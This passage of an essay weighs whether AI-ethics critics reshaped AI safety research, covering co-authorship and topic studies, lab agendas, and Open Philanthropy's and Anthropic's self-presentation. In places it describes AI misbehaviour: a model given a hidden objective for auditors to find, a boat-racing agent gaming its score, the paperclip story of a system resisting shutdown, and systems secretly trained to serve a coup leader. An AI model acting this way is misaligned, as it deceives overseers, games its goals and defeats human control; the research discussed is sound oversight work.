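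Another possible explanation is how the collection was built. The database search that supplied the older safety papers ended in November 2023, so the later ones presumably come from the lists of laboratories and other organisations. Those lists include the Centre for the Governance of AI, RAND and other groups that write about policy. Replacing papers on robot control with papers on regulation would move the safety average towards ethics even if no researcher had changed subject.

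A third possibility is that the technology changed. Safety researchers used to run many of their experiments on simulated agents that had to learn a task without breaking a rule. Many now study chatbots, and a paper about what a chatbot tells its users resembles an ethics paper more than a paper about a simulated robot does.

Researchers could test two of these explanations fairly easily. They could have one AI model rewrite every abstract since 2018 in the same style and then recompute the similarities. If the drift disappeared, style was probably the cause. They could also repeat the comparison using only organisations that published throughout the period, which would remove most of the effect of adding new ones. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did neither. They used the graph to help draw up their categories and otherwise left it out of their argument.

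Ethics papers address bias far more often than labour or energy use. When one of the researchers labelled the risks that papers address, bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, abuse of crowdworkers and other data labourers 16 times, and the energy use of AI 14 times. A safety paper that becomes more like the average ethics paper is therefore mostly moving towards work on bias, and might get no closer to the labour research that critics also wanted.

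Some differences between the fields remain despite the drift. Methods that give affected people a part in designing a system are almost absent from the safety papers, although they are standard in the sociotechnical approach that critics recommended. Words such as "injustice" and "recourse" are almost entirely confined to the ethics papers, as "catastrophic" is to the safety papers. Safety research may also have influenced ethics research, since ethics researchers have begun to study two long-standing safety topics, jailbreaking (getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and the poisoning of training data.

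### Who writes with whom

In a separate study, *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (first released in December 2025), Roytburg and Miller (2026) looked at researchers rather than the words they use. They started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used an AI model to discard papers that were not really about either field. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

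A paper counted as "pure safety" if it matched only safety terms, "pure ethics" if it matched only ethics terms, and "mixed" if it matched both. About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Each author was labelled the same way, based on all of that person's papers.

The main measure is homophily, the tendency of people to associate with others like themselves. In a network with ten co-authorship links, for example, four might join two safety researchers, four might join two ethics researchers, and two might join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Eight of the ten links would stay within one field, so homophily would be 80%. For safety alone it would be 67%, because four of the six links involving a safety researcher lead to another safety researcher.

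In the real network, Roytburg and Miller found an overall homophily of 83.1%, with 73.5% for safety and 68.2% for ethics. These figures imply that out of every 100 links, about 47 join two safety researchers, 36 join two ethics researchers, and 17 cross between the fields. If authors had chosen their partners without regard to field, about 49 would have crossed, so collaboration between the fields is about a third as common as expected by chance.

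The network includes only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and Roytburg and Miller classify 51% of them as mixed. If half the authors belong to both fields, it seems impossible for four-fifths of collaborations to stay within one field.

The explanation is that the homophily figures have room for only two groups. The 47, 36 and 17 links already add up to 100, with nothing left over for mixed authors. Roytburg and Miller must have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to one side. The choice makes a large difference. Suppose the small network gains ten more links, each with a mixed author at one end:

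- If the count ignores the new links, homophily is still eight out of ten, or 80%.
- If it includes them but treats mixed authors as a third group, only eight links out of 20 join two people from the same field, and homophily falls to 40%.
- If it assigns each mixed author to the field they write about more, and eight of the new links then fall within one field, homophily is 16 out of 20, which is 80% again.

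The 83.1% figure thus fairly describes how a two-way division looks. Roytburg and Miller describe it as meaning that four out of five collaborations join specialists who never work in the other field, but their own count of mixed authors shows that this can't be right.

The 51% figure has the opposite fault, because a single paper that matches a term from each list is enough to make its author "mixed". If one paper in ten does so, a specialist who writes five papers has a 41% chance of being counted as mixed. Among authors with only one paper, 9% are mixed. Many of the mixed authors are probably safety researchers who once used an ethics keyword, or ethics researchers who once used a safety keyword. A better measure would require, for instance, that at least a fifth of an author's papers belong to each field.

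Roytburg and Miller also argue that the links between safety and ethics are fragile, since 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the bridging connections. Their own tests weaken this claim. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest co-authorship chains between safety and ethics researchers, but the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the field labels at random. A few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together, so the concentration is weak evidence of anything specific to safety and ethics.

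Removing the 400 best-connected authors raised homophily from 83.1% to 90.7%, which suggests that they collaborate across the fields more than others do.

The distances between researchers give a more mixed result than the paper's title implies. Of all pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher, 16.9% are connected by five or fewer co-authorship steps. Random labels would give 21.5%, so there is a real gap. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected this closely, a lower share than for the cross-field pairs. AI ethics seems to consist of many small groups, some as remote from one another as from AI safety.

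A group of doctoral students in the social sciences made a smaller map, of safety research alone. It shows links among the 1,815 people who wrote 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, which the students picked by hand to represent what practitioners regard as the canon. Over 95% of these people belonged to one connected network. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind produced the most papers, but universities were more central because the companies' researchers collaborated less with outsiders. A small group of people with several affiliations, many of whom had moved between universities and companies in mid-career, held the network together.

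The students call this a trading zone between institutions, a looser picture than the single "epistemic community" in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. If they are right, universities are a likely route for outside ideas, since safety researchers there may work near ethicists. But 200 papers is a small sample, given that one training programme alone has contributed to nearly that many. Such programmes also recruit mentors from universities and take on students who may list their university as their affiliation, so universities could look more central than they are. Because the map includes only safety papers, it can't show how often safety researchers work with ethicists.

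### Similar subjects, separate authors

One study finds that safety papers are becoming more like ethics papers, and another finds that safety and ethics researchers mostly keep apart. Both findings can be true, because separate groups can produce similar work when they write about the same subject. After 2022, both fields had the same new and widely used technology to write about.

The embeddings show a trend over time, but Roytburg and Miller combined six years of papers in one network, so their overall figure would not show whether collaboration between the fields had doubled after 2023. Their papers come only from conferences, while the other collection includes preprints and policy reports. Both pairs of researchers argue for bringing the fields together. Roytburg and Miller presented their paper at a conference whose organisers exist for that purpose, and they had some reason to emphasise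 the gap between the fields.

Co-authorship is a poor test of whether critics had influence. Roytburg and Miller preferred it to citations because it is a clear sign of active collaboration, which was reasonable for their purpose. But a safety researcher could be persuaded by a hostile article, perhaps one of Gebru's, and change projects without ever meeting its author. That change would show up in data on topics, but the researcher might keep the same co-authors. A safety researcher and an ethicist might also write a paper together just because they share an office. The separation between the two groups of authors is therefore only weak evidence against the critics' influence.

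The change in wording is only slight evidence that outside critiques changed the research agenda, because it has too many other possible explanations. One, which would apply even if every paper and every embedding were accurate, is that the field has grown so fast that most of its authors are new. By one count, based on an AI model's reading of titles and abstracts, three leading machine-learning conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019, and the two of them held so far in 2026 accepted 999. A known safety organisation or funder was involved in five of the nine papers from 2019, but in only 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available.

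Newcomers on this scale can change a field's mix of topics without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a field's original authors publish 100 papers in 2019, five of them about social harms, and do the same in 2025. Newcomers publish another 900 papers in 2025, 145 of them about social harms. The share of such papers has tripled, from 5% to 15%. Critics might have influenced some newcomers' choice of topic, perhaps because they read *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* as students. But the newcomers might equally have chosen their topics because there were jobs in language models.

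A study of the critics' influence would follow the same people over time. It could take every safety researcher who published both before 2021 and after 2023, and compare how topics changed among those who cited a particular critique, such as Lazar and Nelson's 2023 article in *Science*, and among similar colleagues who did not. Citations would link a dated critique to a dated paper, which average wording and co-authorship cannot do. But researchers who were already turning to social harms would be more likely to cite the article, so the investigators would still have to ask them when their projects began.

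## Research programmes at laboratories and institutes

Counts of papers and co-authors can show that researchers changed topics, but seldom why. Organisations sometimes give their reasons in research papers, agendas and acknowledgements, which include dates and names and so suit the four-part test. However, a citation or acknowledgement may only be polite.

Three changes look like concessions to the critics. Laboratories began to study AI in its social setting, safety researchers started working on questions of power and gradual harm, and tests on real models replaced many of the old thought experiments.

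### AI in its social setting

Three months after Lazar and Nelson called in *Science* for sociotechnical research, Google DeepMind published work close to what they had asked for. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, proposed testing AI at three layers: capability, human interaction and systemic impact. For misinformation, testers would ask how often a system states falsehoods, whether its users believe them, and whether trust in shared media declines once such systems are common.

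The paper came out three months after the *Science* article, took the direction the article had called for, and cites it as one of four sources for a "sociotechnical gap" in how people assess AI. That seems to meet three of the four conditions. But three months is very little time for thirteen people to devise a framework, survey every relevant test they knew of and write a long report. Weidinger had also led a DeepMind catalogue of the ethical and social risks of language models in 2021, so the team was already working on the subject.

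Older criticism is a more likely influence, and some of it came from inside the company. Two of the four cited sources had authors at Google or DeepMind. William Isaac, the last author of the evaluation paper, also co-wrote one of those sources, a 2020 paper on decolonial theory and AI. The team also thanked Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had worked on the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights at the White House office that Nelson led. So AI-ethics ideas reached this research through colleagues and advisers as well as through articles. But a company that hires critics may still not accept their criticism. Google also employed Gebru, until the dispute over *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*.

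Weidinger and colleagues give more credit to technology. They write that the spread of generative AI makes its risks easier and more urgent to evaluate, and that recent advances are "forcing a collapse" of the division between the two research communities. The two explanations are fairly compatible, because people with a background in ethics shaped what the tests should cover, while the popularity of chatbots gave the company a reason to want tests.

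The proposal also shows how far practice lagged behind it. Most of the tests the team found measured only what a system could produce, and 75% dealt with text. Of the 83 tests of "representation harms", such as stereotyping, 17% covered binary gender and occupation, and few considered disability, age, religion or social class. Weidinger and colleagues added that governments and other outside groups are often best placed to assess systemic impact, because they can take a long view and have access to public data. That is reasonable, but it means the laboratory accepted the critics' subject while assigning much of the work on it to outside groups.

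OpenAI and Anthropic have also studied how people use AI. OpenAI published its lessons on the misuse of language models in March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and before Gebru's article on effective altruism. A year later, its researchers estimated which occupations such models would affect. Anthropic built Clio, a tool that finds patterns in users' conversations while protecting their privacy, and an index of the kinds of work people do with its models. These projects are about real users, as the critics wanted, but any company has commercial reasons to learn what its customers do with its product.

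Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, find such work too narrow. They point out that Clio examined only people using Anthropic's own app and left out businesses that build products on its models, where some of the app's safeguards may be missing. They also think that OpenAI, after an early start in studying deployed systems, shifted towards existential risk and profitable products. If they are right about OpenAI, it did the opposite of what critics wanted during the years when their criticism was strongest.

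The clearest acknowledgement of Lazar and Nelson is in *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, January 2025), which no single laboratory owns. Its fourteen authors include Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, and David Krueger. It cites Lazar and Nelson for its central idea, that AI systems are part of larger systems which include people, and aims to identify research that would serve both sides of the old quarrel. It meets the third condition about as well as any document could, but it only lists work to be done, and its authors' employers had not promised to do that work.

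### Power and gradual harm

AI ethics researchers have always studied power, usually the power that companies and governments hold over workers, defendants and people claiming benefits. Safety researchers worried more about machines taking power from everyone. Kasirzadeh (2024) tried to connect these concerns in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*.

In the usual scenario, which Kasirzadeh calls "decisive", a superintelligent system acts and humanity dies or permanently loses control. In the "accumulative" alternative, many smaller harms weaken society until a shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. For example, fake videos might destroy trust in elections while automation throws millions out of work and hackers keep disrupting the electricity supply. A country might survive any one of these, but together they could leave it unable to cope with a financial crisis that it would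 once have managed, and its collapse could spread to its trading partners.

One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, citing COVID-19 as a local crisis that became global within months. The example shows that disruption can spread quickly, but the world recovered from COVID-19, and an existential catastrophe by definition allows no recovery. The argument still lacks a reason why accumulated damage would be permanent.

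Kasirzadeh draws on the critics, citing Bender and Gebru on language models, Torres on the history of existential risk, and Ahmed and colleagues on the divisions between the research communities. In a footnote, Kasirzadeh suggests that the fields split partly because leading writers on existential risk subscribed to rationalism, effective altruism or longtermism. The paper concludes that safety researchers should give "equal attention" to how social harms might build up into existential ones.

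This is good evidence that outside criticism entered the debate on existential risk, but weak evidence that it changed anybody's mind there, because Kasirzadeh was already working on the ethics of AI and had co-written DeepMind's 2021 catalogue. Some critics also wouldn't accept the argument's reason for studying present harms. It gives safety researchers a reason to study wrongful arrests if these help to bring down a society, whereas Gebru thinks the arrests are reason enough.

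A year later, safety researchers made a similar argument. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending accounts for about 70% of it, so businesses depend on people to make things and to buy them. Governments depend on taxpayers and soldiers. If AI replaced most human labour, this dependence would weaken, and people could lose their influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

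Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies and sharing out the money would only shift the problem to the state. A government that depends on AI profits has much less reason to listen to its citizens than one that depends on their taxes, and it can threaten to stop paying them an income. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, making each remedy harder to adopt.

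This sounds much like what critics of the technology industry had been saying for years, but the reference list suggests a different origin. It includes Bostrom's 2002 paper, which described a slow erosion of human values, and a 2019 essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about a "slow-rolling catastrophe". None of the entries lists Gebru, Bender, Torres or Kate Crawford, who writes about the labour and resources behind AI, as first author. Kulveit and colleagues quote Kasirzadeh's paper, though, so the critics' ideas may have reached them second-hand. They also cite a paper on corporate capitalism from AIES, the AI-ethics conference.

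A reference list is a poor guide to what its authors had read, so the missing names don't prove that they didn't know the criticism. Krueger and Deger Turan helped write both *Gradual Disempowerment* and the sociotechnical agenda, which are dated the same month, but only one of the documents cites Lazar and Nelson. At least two of the authors therefore almost certainly knew the argument.

Safety researchers had also begun studying power before the best-known attacks on their ideology. In *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, presented at AIES in August 2022, Clarke and Whittlestone made power and inequality one of five areas to study. Their reasons were longtermist: AI could shift wealth and political power for a very long time, or help a totalitarian regime last indefinitely. Critics may still have influenced them somewhat, since Whittlestone had co-written the 2020 paper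 on hostility between the "near-term" and "long-term" camps and so knew the complaints well.

Research on AI-enabled coups has an even more obvious origin inside the movement. In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that anyone trying to seize a country today needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can refuse. Advanced AI could remove this obstacle in three ways. A ruler could replace staff with systems that obey only the ruler, a company's chief executive could secretly train systems to be loyal to the executive, or a small group could keep the most powerful systems for itself.

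Their estimate of how many workers AI might replace shows how speculative this research still is. It starts from a forecast that the largest AI company could have the computing power for 10²³ operations a second in 2030. If AI used computing power as efficiently as a human brain, which is estimated to perform between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ operations a second, the company could run between a million and ten billion human-level workers. Giving a ten-thousandfold range is an honest way to show uncertainty, but it won't satisfy someone who thinks safety research relies too much on imagined futures.

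Davidson and Finnveden did most of the research while working at Open Philanthropy. They thank, among others, William MacAskill; Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy; and Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies coups. They cite Christian Sandvig and Deborah Raji, whose auditing research belongs to the AI-ethics tradition, for the idea that outsiders should audit AI systems. So they borrowed a remedy from that field, but nothing in the acknowledgements or the argument suggests that critics from the field had persuaded them to study power.

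The report complicates critics' suspicion that AI safety donors close to AI companies pay for warnings that suit those companies. In it, two employees of the largest donor named the leaders of AI projects among the people most likely to attempt a coup, and recommended stronger outside oversight. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *AI-enabled coups*, worried that leaders who believed the warning might install their own allies to supervise the laboratories, or race harder against China. That possibility is awkward for the authors, but it would be a strange reason not to study the risk.

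*Gradual Disempowerment* and the coup report moved towards a subject the critics care about, but kept much of the old way of thinking. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises a new class of gradual scenarios, including Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's, for sharing the assumption that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. Gebru and Torres want people to stop trying to build AGI, and research on how to live with ever more capable systems doesn't meet that demand, even when it recommends limits on those systems.

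### From thought experiments to tests

The best-known argument that AI poses an existential risk used to be a story about paperclips. In Bostrom's 2003 version, a superintelligent system whose only aim is to make paperclips prevents people from switching it off and may use their bodies as raw material. The story assumes that a system of any intelligence could have almost any aim, and that very different aims lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and gathering resources. Nobody could test either claim on a machine in 2003.

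Researchers can now check parts of this argument. Davidson and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment in which researchers gave a language model a hidden objective and challenged teams to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed. The result matters to governments because an auditor may need more access than an ordinary customer has.

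Researchers use some tests to study problems that don't exist yet. Harding and Kirk-Giannini describe "sandwiching", a method for studying how people could supervise an AI that knows more than they do. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than its supervisor but worse than an expert. A person without medical training might, for example, try to get reliable medical advice from a model, and a doctor would then judge the result. If the supervisor did well, their technique might also work when no expert is good enough to check. Ajeya Cotra, then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, proposed sandwiching in 2021.

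The dates suggest that researchers turned to such experiments because they finally had something to test, rather than because critics demanded evidence. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper written mostly by researchers at Google and OpenAI, set much of the field's early technical agenda by focusing on accidents in real machine-learning systems. That December, OpenAI described a program that was supposed to win a boat-racing game but learned to circle and collect points instead. Gebru's article on effective altruism appeared six years later.

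Researchers also chose experiments according to what AI could do at the time. The boat-racing program could exploit a badly chosen score, but it couldn't give medical advice, argue for an answer or conceal an aim it had been given. If critics had been the main cause of the changes in research, one would expect a sharper break around 2022 or 2023, and more experiments on the harms they cared about.

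Outside critics could still have affected the standard of proof. A researcher who expects a hostile reader may run an extra control or make a more modest claim without giving the reason in the paper. But the interviews with safety experts showed that the complaint about relying on untested theory was also common within the field, so the sequence of experiments doesn't distinguish outside pressure from inside pressure.

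The tests don't meet an important part of the critics' demand. Strauss and colleagues object that most of them are run before release, draw on failures already found in older models, and can't reveal harms nobody thought to look for. They had two AI models sort the research papers on testing, and only about 15% to 35% dealt substantively with systems in use. Planting an objective for auditors to find has the same limitation. Finding it shows that an auditor can detect what a researcher hid, but not how often ordinary training produces such objectives or how they affect people outside the laboratory.

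### What companies publish

A company can publish one excellent paper on the social effects of AI while the rest of its research has other priorities. To measure the balance of research topics, Strauss and colleagues collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written by staff at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. An AI model classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

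They credited each institution according to its share of the authors, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. By this measure, the companies produced 1,527 papers and the universities 3,578. They then searched by keyword for subjects that matter once people are using a system. The percentages below are shares of each group's total papers.

| Subject | Company papers | University papers |
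|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
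| Copyright and the sources of data | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

Together, these subjects appear in only 4% of company papers. Strauss and colleagues also report that company research increasingly concentrates on alignment and pre-release testing, while attention to bias has declined. They conclude that commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risk, have shaped what the companies study. This trend suggests that critics had not substantially changed the companies' agendas by early 2025.

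The 4% figure is a share of all research on generative AI, and safety and reliability made up only 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The listed subjects made up only 6% of the universities' research, although universities sell no chatbots, so companies' lack of interest can't fully explain the low share. Strauss and colleagues suggest that ideas about existential risk spread to universities too, through centres at Berkeley and Stanford. But most computer scientists at six large universities have no connection with these centres, and many may find it easier to study a model than its users, because companies keep usage data to themselves.

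The breakdown also helps to separate the two proposed causes, commercial interest and ideology. Relative to their output, companies wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities did, but about misinformation only a third as often. Fear of extinction gives nobody a special reason to prefer accuracy as a subject, whereas a company selling a chatbot to law firms loses customers if the chatbot invents court cases. In this part of the data, commercial interest explains the pattern better than ideology does.

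Publications also miss some of what companies do. Strauss and colleagues left out system cards, the reports that companies issue with new models, so a company that now reports its bias tests only in system cards would seem to have stopped testing. They also found a steep fall in Google DeepMind's published research between 2023 and 2024, which may mean that the company was withholding more results for competitive reasons. Their figures are better evidence of what companies publish than of what they study. Critics who want outsiders to be able to check companies' results can still fairly complain about the research that goes unpublished.

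### Labour, environment, participation and data rights

Most of the subjects that critics call neglected do appear in the laboratories' documents. DeepMind's 2023 list of harms included exploitative labour in building AI systems, environmental damage, and the use of artists' work without their consent. But a harm can stay on such a list for years without anyone measuring it, and DeepMind's survey found that tests for socioeconomic and environmental harms were especially scarce.

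**Labour** has received the most attention, but largely in a different sense from the one the critics meant. OpenAI and Anthropic have studied which jobs AI might change or which tasks people give it. Gebru and other critics also wanted research on the poorly paid people who label data and view violent material so that models can learn to avoid it. A laboratory could forecast AI's effects on office workers in detail without examining conditions at its own contractors. Strauss and colleagues had no category for labour, so their data can't show how often companies studied either subject.

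They had none for the environment either. Weidinger and colleagues explained how to measure environmental impact by recording the energy a model uses for each answer, then examining the electricity grid and water supply around the data centres. The first step needs only the company's own figures, but the second depends on where the company builds, and the result could embarrass it in a planning dispute. A laboratory that cared only about extinction might ignore the environment, but so might any other business with large electricity bills and worried neighbours.

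Participation is harder to grant than another research topic because it would change who makes decisions. Stanford Ethics in Society, reporting on a workshop that Lazar helped to organise, noted that community advocacy groups were missing from much of the work on AI safety. The participants were unsure what role these groups should have. Weidinger and colleagues favoured inclusive ways of choosing what to test, but warned that careless inclusion can exploit the people it is supposed to help. For example, a disability group might be asked to spend weeks testing a chatbot without pay or any power over decisions. Letting the group delay the chatbot's release would be much closer to what critics mean by participation, but companies would find that much less attractive.

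Data rights come last in the table, with five papers out of more than 5,000. The true number is probably higher, since the search used phrases such as "copyright law" and "dataset licensing" and would have missed a paper that used only "copyright infringement". But it would need to be many times higher to match medicine or misinformation. The companies had a strong reason not to publish on this subject, because by spring 2025 they faced nearly 30 copyright lawsuits, and a frank paper about where training data came from could have helped the plaintiffs.

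Gaps persisted into 2026, including on discrimination, as Silva and Oduro's review of companies' safety frameworks showed. Public funding through UK AISI's Alignment Project has done little to fill them, because the project pays for alignment research and critics had asked for more money for other subjects.

### What "safety" should cover

Some of these omissions look different under the broad definition of "safety" that Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend. They argue for this definition by considering what purpose the concept serves. A field's boundaries affect whose work its members read, who gets grants and whom governments consult. They therefore want researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms to work more closely together, and they want both groups to take part in political discussions of AI safety.

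Their best argument is that much of the work is already the same. A tester may check whether a language model will write hate speech and whether it will explain how to make a dangerous chemical. An engineer can use similar tools to search training data for racist material and for weapons instructions. It would be odd to call only half of this work safety research. Judging each project on its merits also avoids dismissing it because of the community it came from.

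Kasirzadeh's *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, published by Tech Policy Press, adds the political argument that a narrow definition of AI safety sidelines the engineers who are already fixing unreliable systems and makes practical lawmakers suspicious of anything that sounds like science fiction. Kasirzadeh would keep unlikely catastrophes on the agenda but give more prominence to risks that people can already measure.

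Opponents think the broader definition hides real differences. The investor Mike Solana told Semafor that preventing human extinction and making generated pictures more diverse were obviously different aims, and that confusing them helped people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The difference matters, although the motive he alleges isn't an argument for it. If a company reports that it spends a tenth of its research budget on safety, a regulator needs to know whether the money went towards preventing bioweapons, bias or wrong answers. A company could satisfy this objection by naming the harm each project is meant to prevent.

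The vagueness of "safety" can also be useful. *Contesting AI Safety*, from Tech Policy Press, calls it a "boundary object", a term that different groups can share without agreeing on exactly what it means. President Biden's 2023 executive order applied the term to issues from civil rights to biosecurity, which gave people with very different worries a reason to support the same document. The same vagueness let officials present competition with China as a matter of AI safety.

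Harding and Kirk-Giannini's proposed definition wouldn't redirect much funding by itself. A donor who considers extinction far more important than discrimination can accept that both are safety problems and keep funding work on extinction. But the donor could no longer justify that choice just by saying that research on discrimination belongs to another field, and would have to defend the view that extinction matters far more.

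The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025, puts this broader conception into practice. Its president, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, is one of the best-known advocates of research on losing control of very capable machines, the subject of his book *Human Compatible*. His leadership of an association with "ethical" in its name is a change from the hostility of 2023. The association gives the two fields a place to meet, which the critics of insularity wanted. But its members still have the same employers and funders, and a safety researcher who wanted to study data workers would need one of them to pay for it.

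## How safety organisations present themselves

Changing an organisation's name is easier than changing its research programme, so outside critics could have changed how safety organisations describe themselves even where they failed to change the research. Since 2022, the field's largest funder has changed its name, Anthropic's leaders have declined to call themselves effective altruists, and researchers who once avoided publicity have begun meeting politicians and speaking at protests. Critics wanted some of these changes, but people selling shares or recruiting donors had their own reasons to want them.

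### A new name for the largest funder

Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025), by its communications director, gives several reasons for the change. For most of its history, the organisation had worked as outsourced staff for Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It now worked with many donors, but outsiders still thought it was the couple's private operation. People also kept confusing it with better-known organisations. The leadership debated the change in February 2025, hired a naming agency, and liked "Coefficient" because a coefficient multiplies whatever is next to it.

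The dates support this explanation. Chief executive Alexander Berger wrote in a 2025 essay for Coefficient Giving that donors other than Good Ventures provided over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, so the work had changed before the name did. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, most of the outside money went to global health. AI safety therefore probably depended on Moskovitz and Tuna about as much as before, and critics of its funding object to that dependence.

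Neither announcement mentions effective altruism, FTX or the critics. Berger told Vox that the new name wasn't meant to solve a problem (*One of the world's most influential philanthropies is changing its name*, 2025). Vox called the funder "inescapably associated with" effective altruism, and an organisation trying to escape that association would have good reason not to mention it. But Coefficient still chooses causes by their importance, neglectedness and tractability, and a name containing the word "efficient" does little to hide a link with effective altruism. The instructions given to the agency would be better evidence than either announcement. If they listed the link as a problem, then critics or FTX probably had some part in the change.

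One stated reason for the name change was that the organisation had become less transparent, whereas critics had asked for more transparency. In 2014 the word "open" referred partly to its unusual transparency. Staff published notes from nearly every conversation with an expert and wrote candidly about the possible downsides of new hires. The organisation gave up most of this as it grew, and many staff came to feel that the name no longer fitted. The new website also replaced the single grants database with a set of featured grants for each fund. Each fund lists the donors who agree to be named, but it is now harder for critics to find out where the money goes.

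Berger argues for funding AI safety as a response to an ordinary market failure. Companies profit at once from more capable models, while the risks are uncertain, come later and fall mostly on other people. This argument doesn't rely on longtermism, so it avoids the claims about trillions of future people that Torres attacks. It would also justify research on discrimination or pollution, which companies impose on others too. Coefficient could therefore meet some of the critics' demands without changing its stated reasons, though those reasons don't require it to.

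### Anthropic and the effective altruist label

In March 2025 *WIRED* asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about effective altruism. Amodei said "I don't identify with that terminology" and that she thought the term was a bit outdated. Amanda Askell, an early employee, had met effective altruists at the company but said the movement was not a theme there.

*Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a post on the EA Forum, listed reasons to find these answers odd:

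- Dario Amodei, the chief executive, was the 43rd person to sign Giving What We Can's pledge.
- Daniela Amodei is married to Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and had joined Anthropic that January.
- Moskovitz, Sam Bankman-Fried and Jaan Tallinn, three of the movement's largest funders, invested early.
- The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can exercise significant control over the company, then had three members. One ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, another had been a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the third ran a charity that GiveWell had long supported.

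*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of the company's first employees came from the AI safety community and many from effective altruism, which fits the list. A commenter on the forum post quoted the couple's 2017 wedding website, on which they called themselves "excited about effective altruism". Other commenters thought it unfair to quote the site, but the quotation suggests that Amodei found the term more acceptable before FTX collapsed.

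An Anthropic employee who identified as an effective altruist, and knew many colleagues who did, also commented that the *WIRED* quotations gave a pretty misleading picture on their own. The employee added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with the movement. The label could therefore hurt the company's standing with people who dislike effective altruists and bring it little loyalty from effective altruists themselves.

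Amodei later gave *TIME* a softer answer, comparing the company's position to that of people whose views overlap with a political ideology but who have no political affiliation. *anormative's quick takes* set the two answers side by side on the same forum. One reply called both public relations. Another suggested that people had laughed at the first answer so much that Anthropic could no longer maintain it. If that's right, criticism changed what the company said about itself. But much of the laughter came from effective altruists, who wanted Anthropic to admit the connection.

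All seven of Anthropic's co-founders kept their pledge to give away 80% of their wealth, which is strongly in keeping with effective altruism. The labels the company's leaders use for themselves are therefore a poor guide to what they will do with their money.

### How much FTX explains

The collapse of FTX in November 2022 is the most obvious rival explanation for this distancing. *TIME* reported that the effective altruist label became a target for criticism after Bankman-Fried's fraud. William MacAskill, in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (October 2025), wrote that much of the movement had adopted a "PR mentality" since the collapse. One commenter on the candour post thought this reaction had done damage too. Although it spared people who hid their affiliation some embarrassment, it left the public to learn about the movement mainly from the scandal.

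FTX fits what happened at Anthropic well, because the company's leaders dropped the name and carried on with the work.

But Bankman-Fried's crimes had nothing to do with AI, and safety researchers might have escaped much of the embarrassment if nobody had connected them to his movement. Gebru's article in *WIRED* made that connection about a month after the bankruptcy. Critics may therefore have made the scandal more damaging to AI organisations. One test would be to compare these organisations with the movement's global health charities, which had the same link to Bankman-Fried but which critics mostly left alone. If both groups dropped the movement's label equally quickly, FTX is a sufficient explanation, but if the AI organisations dropped it faster, something else also contributed.

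A safety company could have distanced itself from effective altruism for reasons other than outside criticism. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who was back within days. People in Silicon Valley widely blamed effective altruism, though the forum commenter who mentioned this thought they were wrong. After that, a company that hires in Silicon Valley might have wanted some distance from the movement even if FTX had never existed.

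Commercial pressure grew as Anthropic prepared to sell shares. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company's October filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and was written to sound as much as possible like a normal company's. Nolan reports that the prospectus did warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". But companies have to tell investors about serious risks, so the warning is weak evidence of what the founders believe, and so is its brevity.

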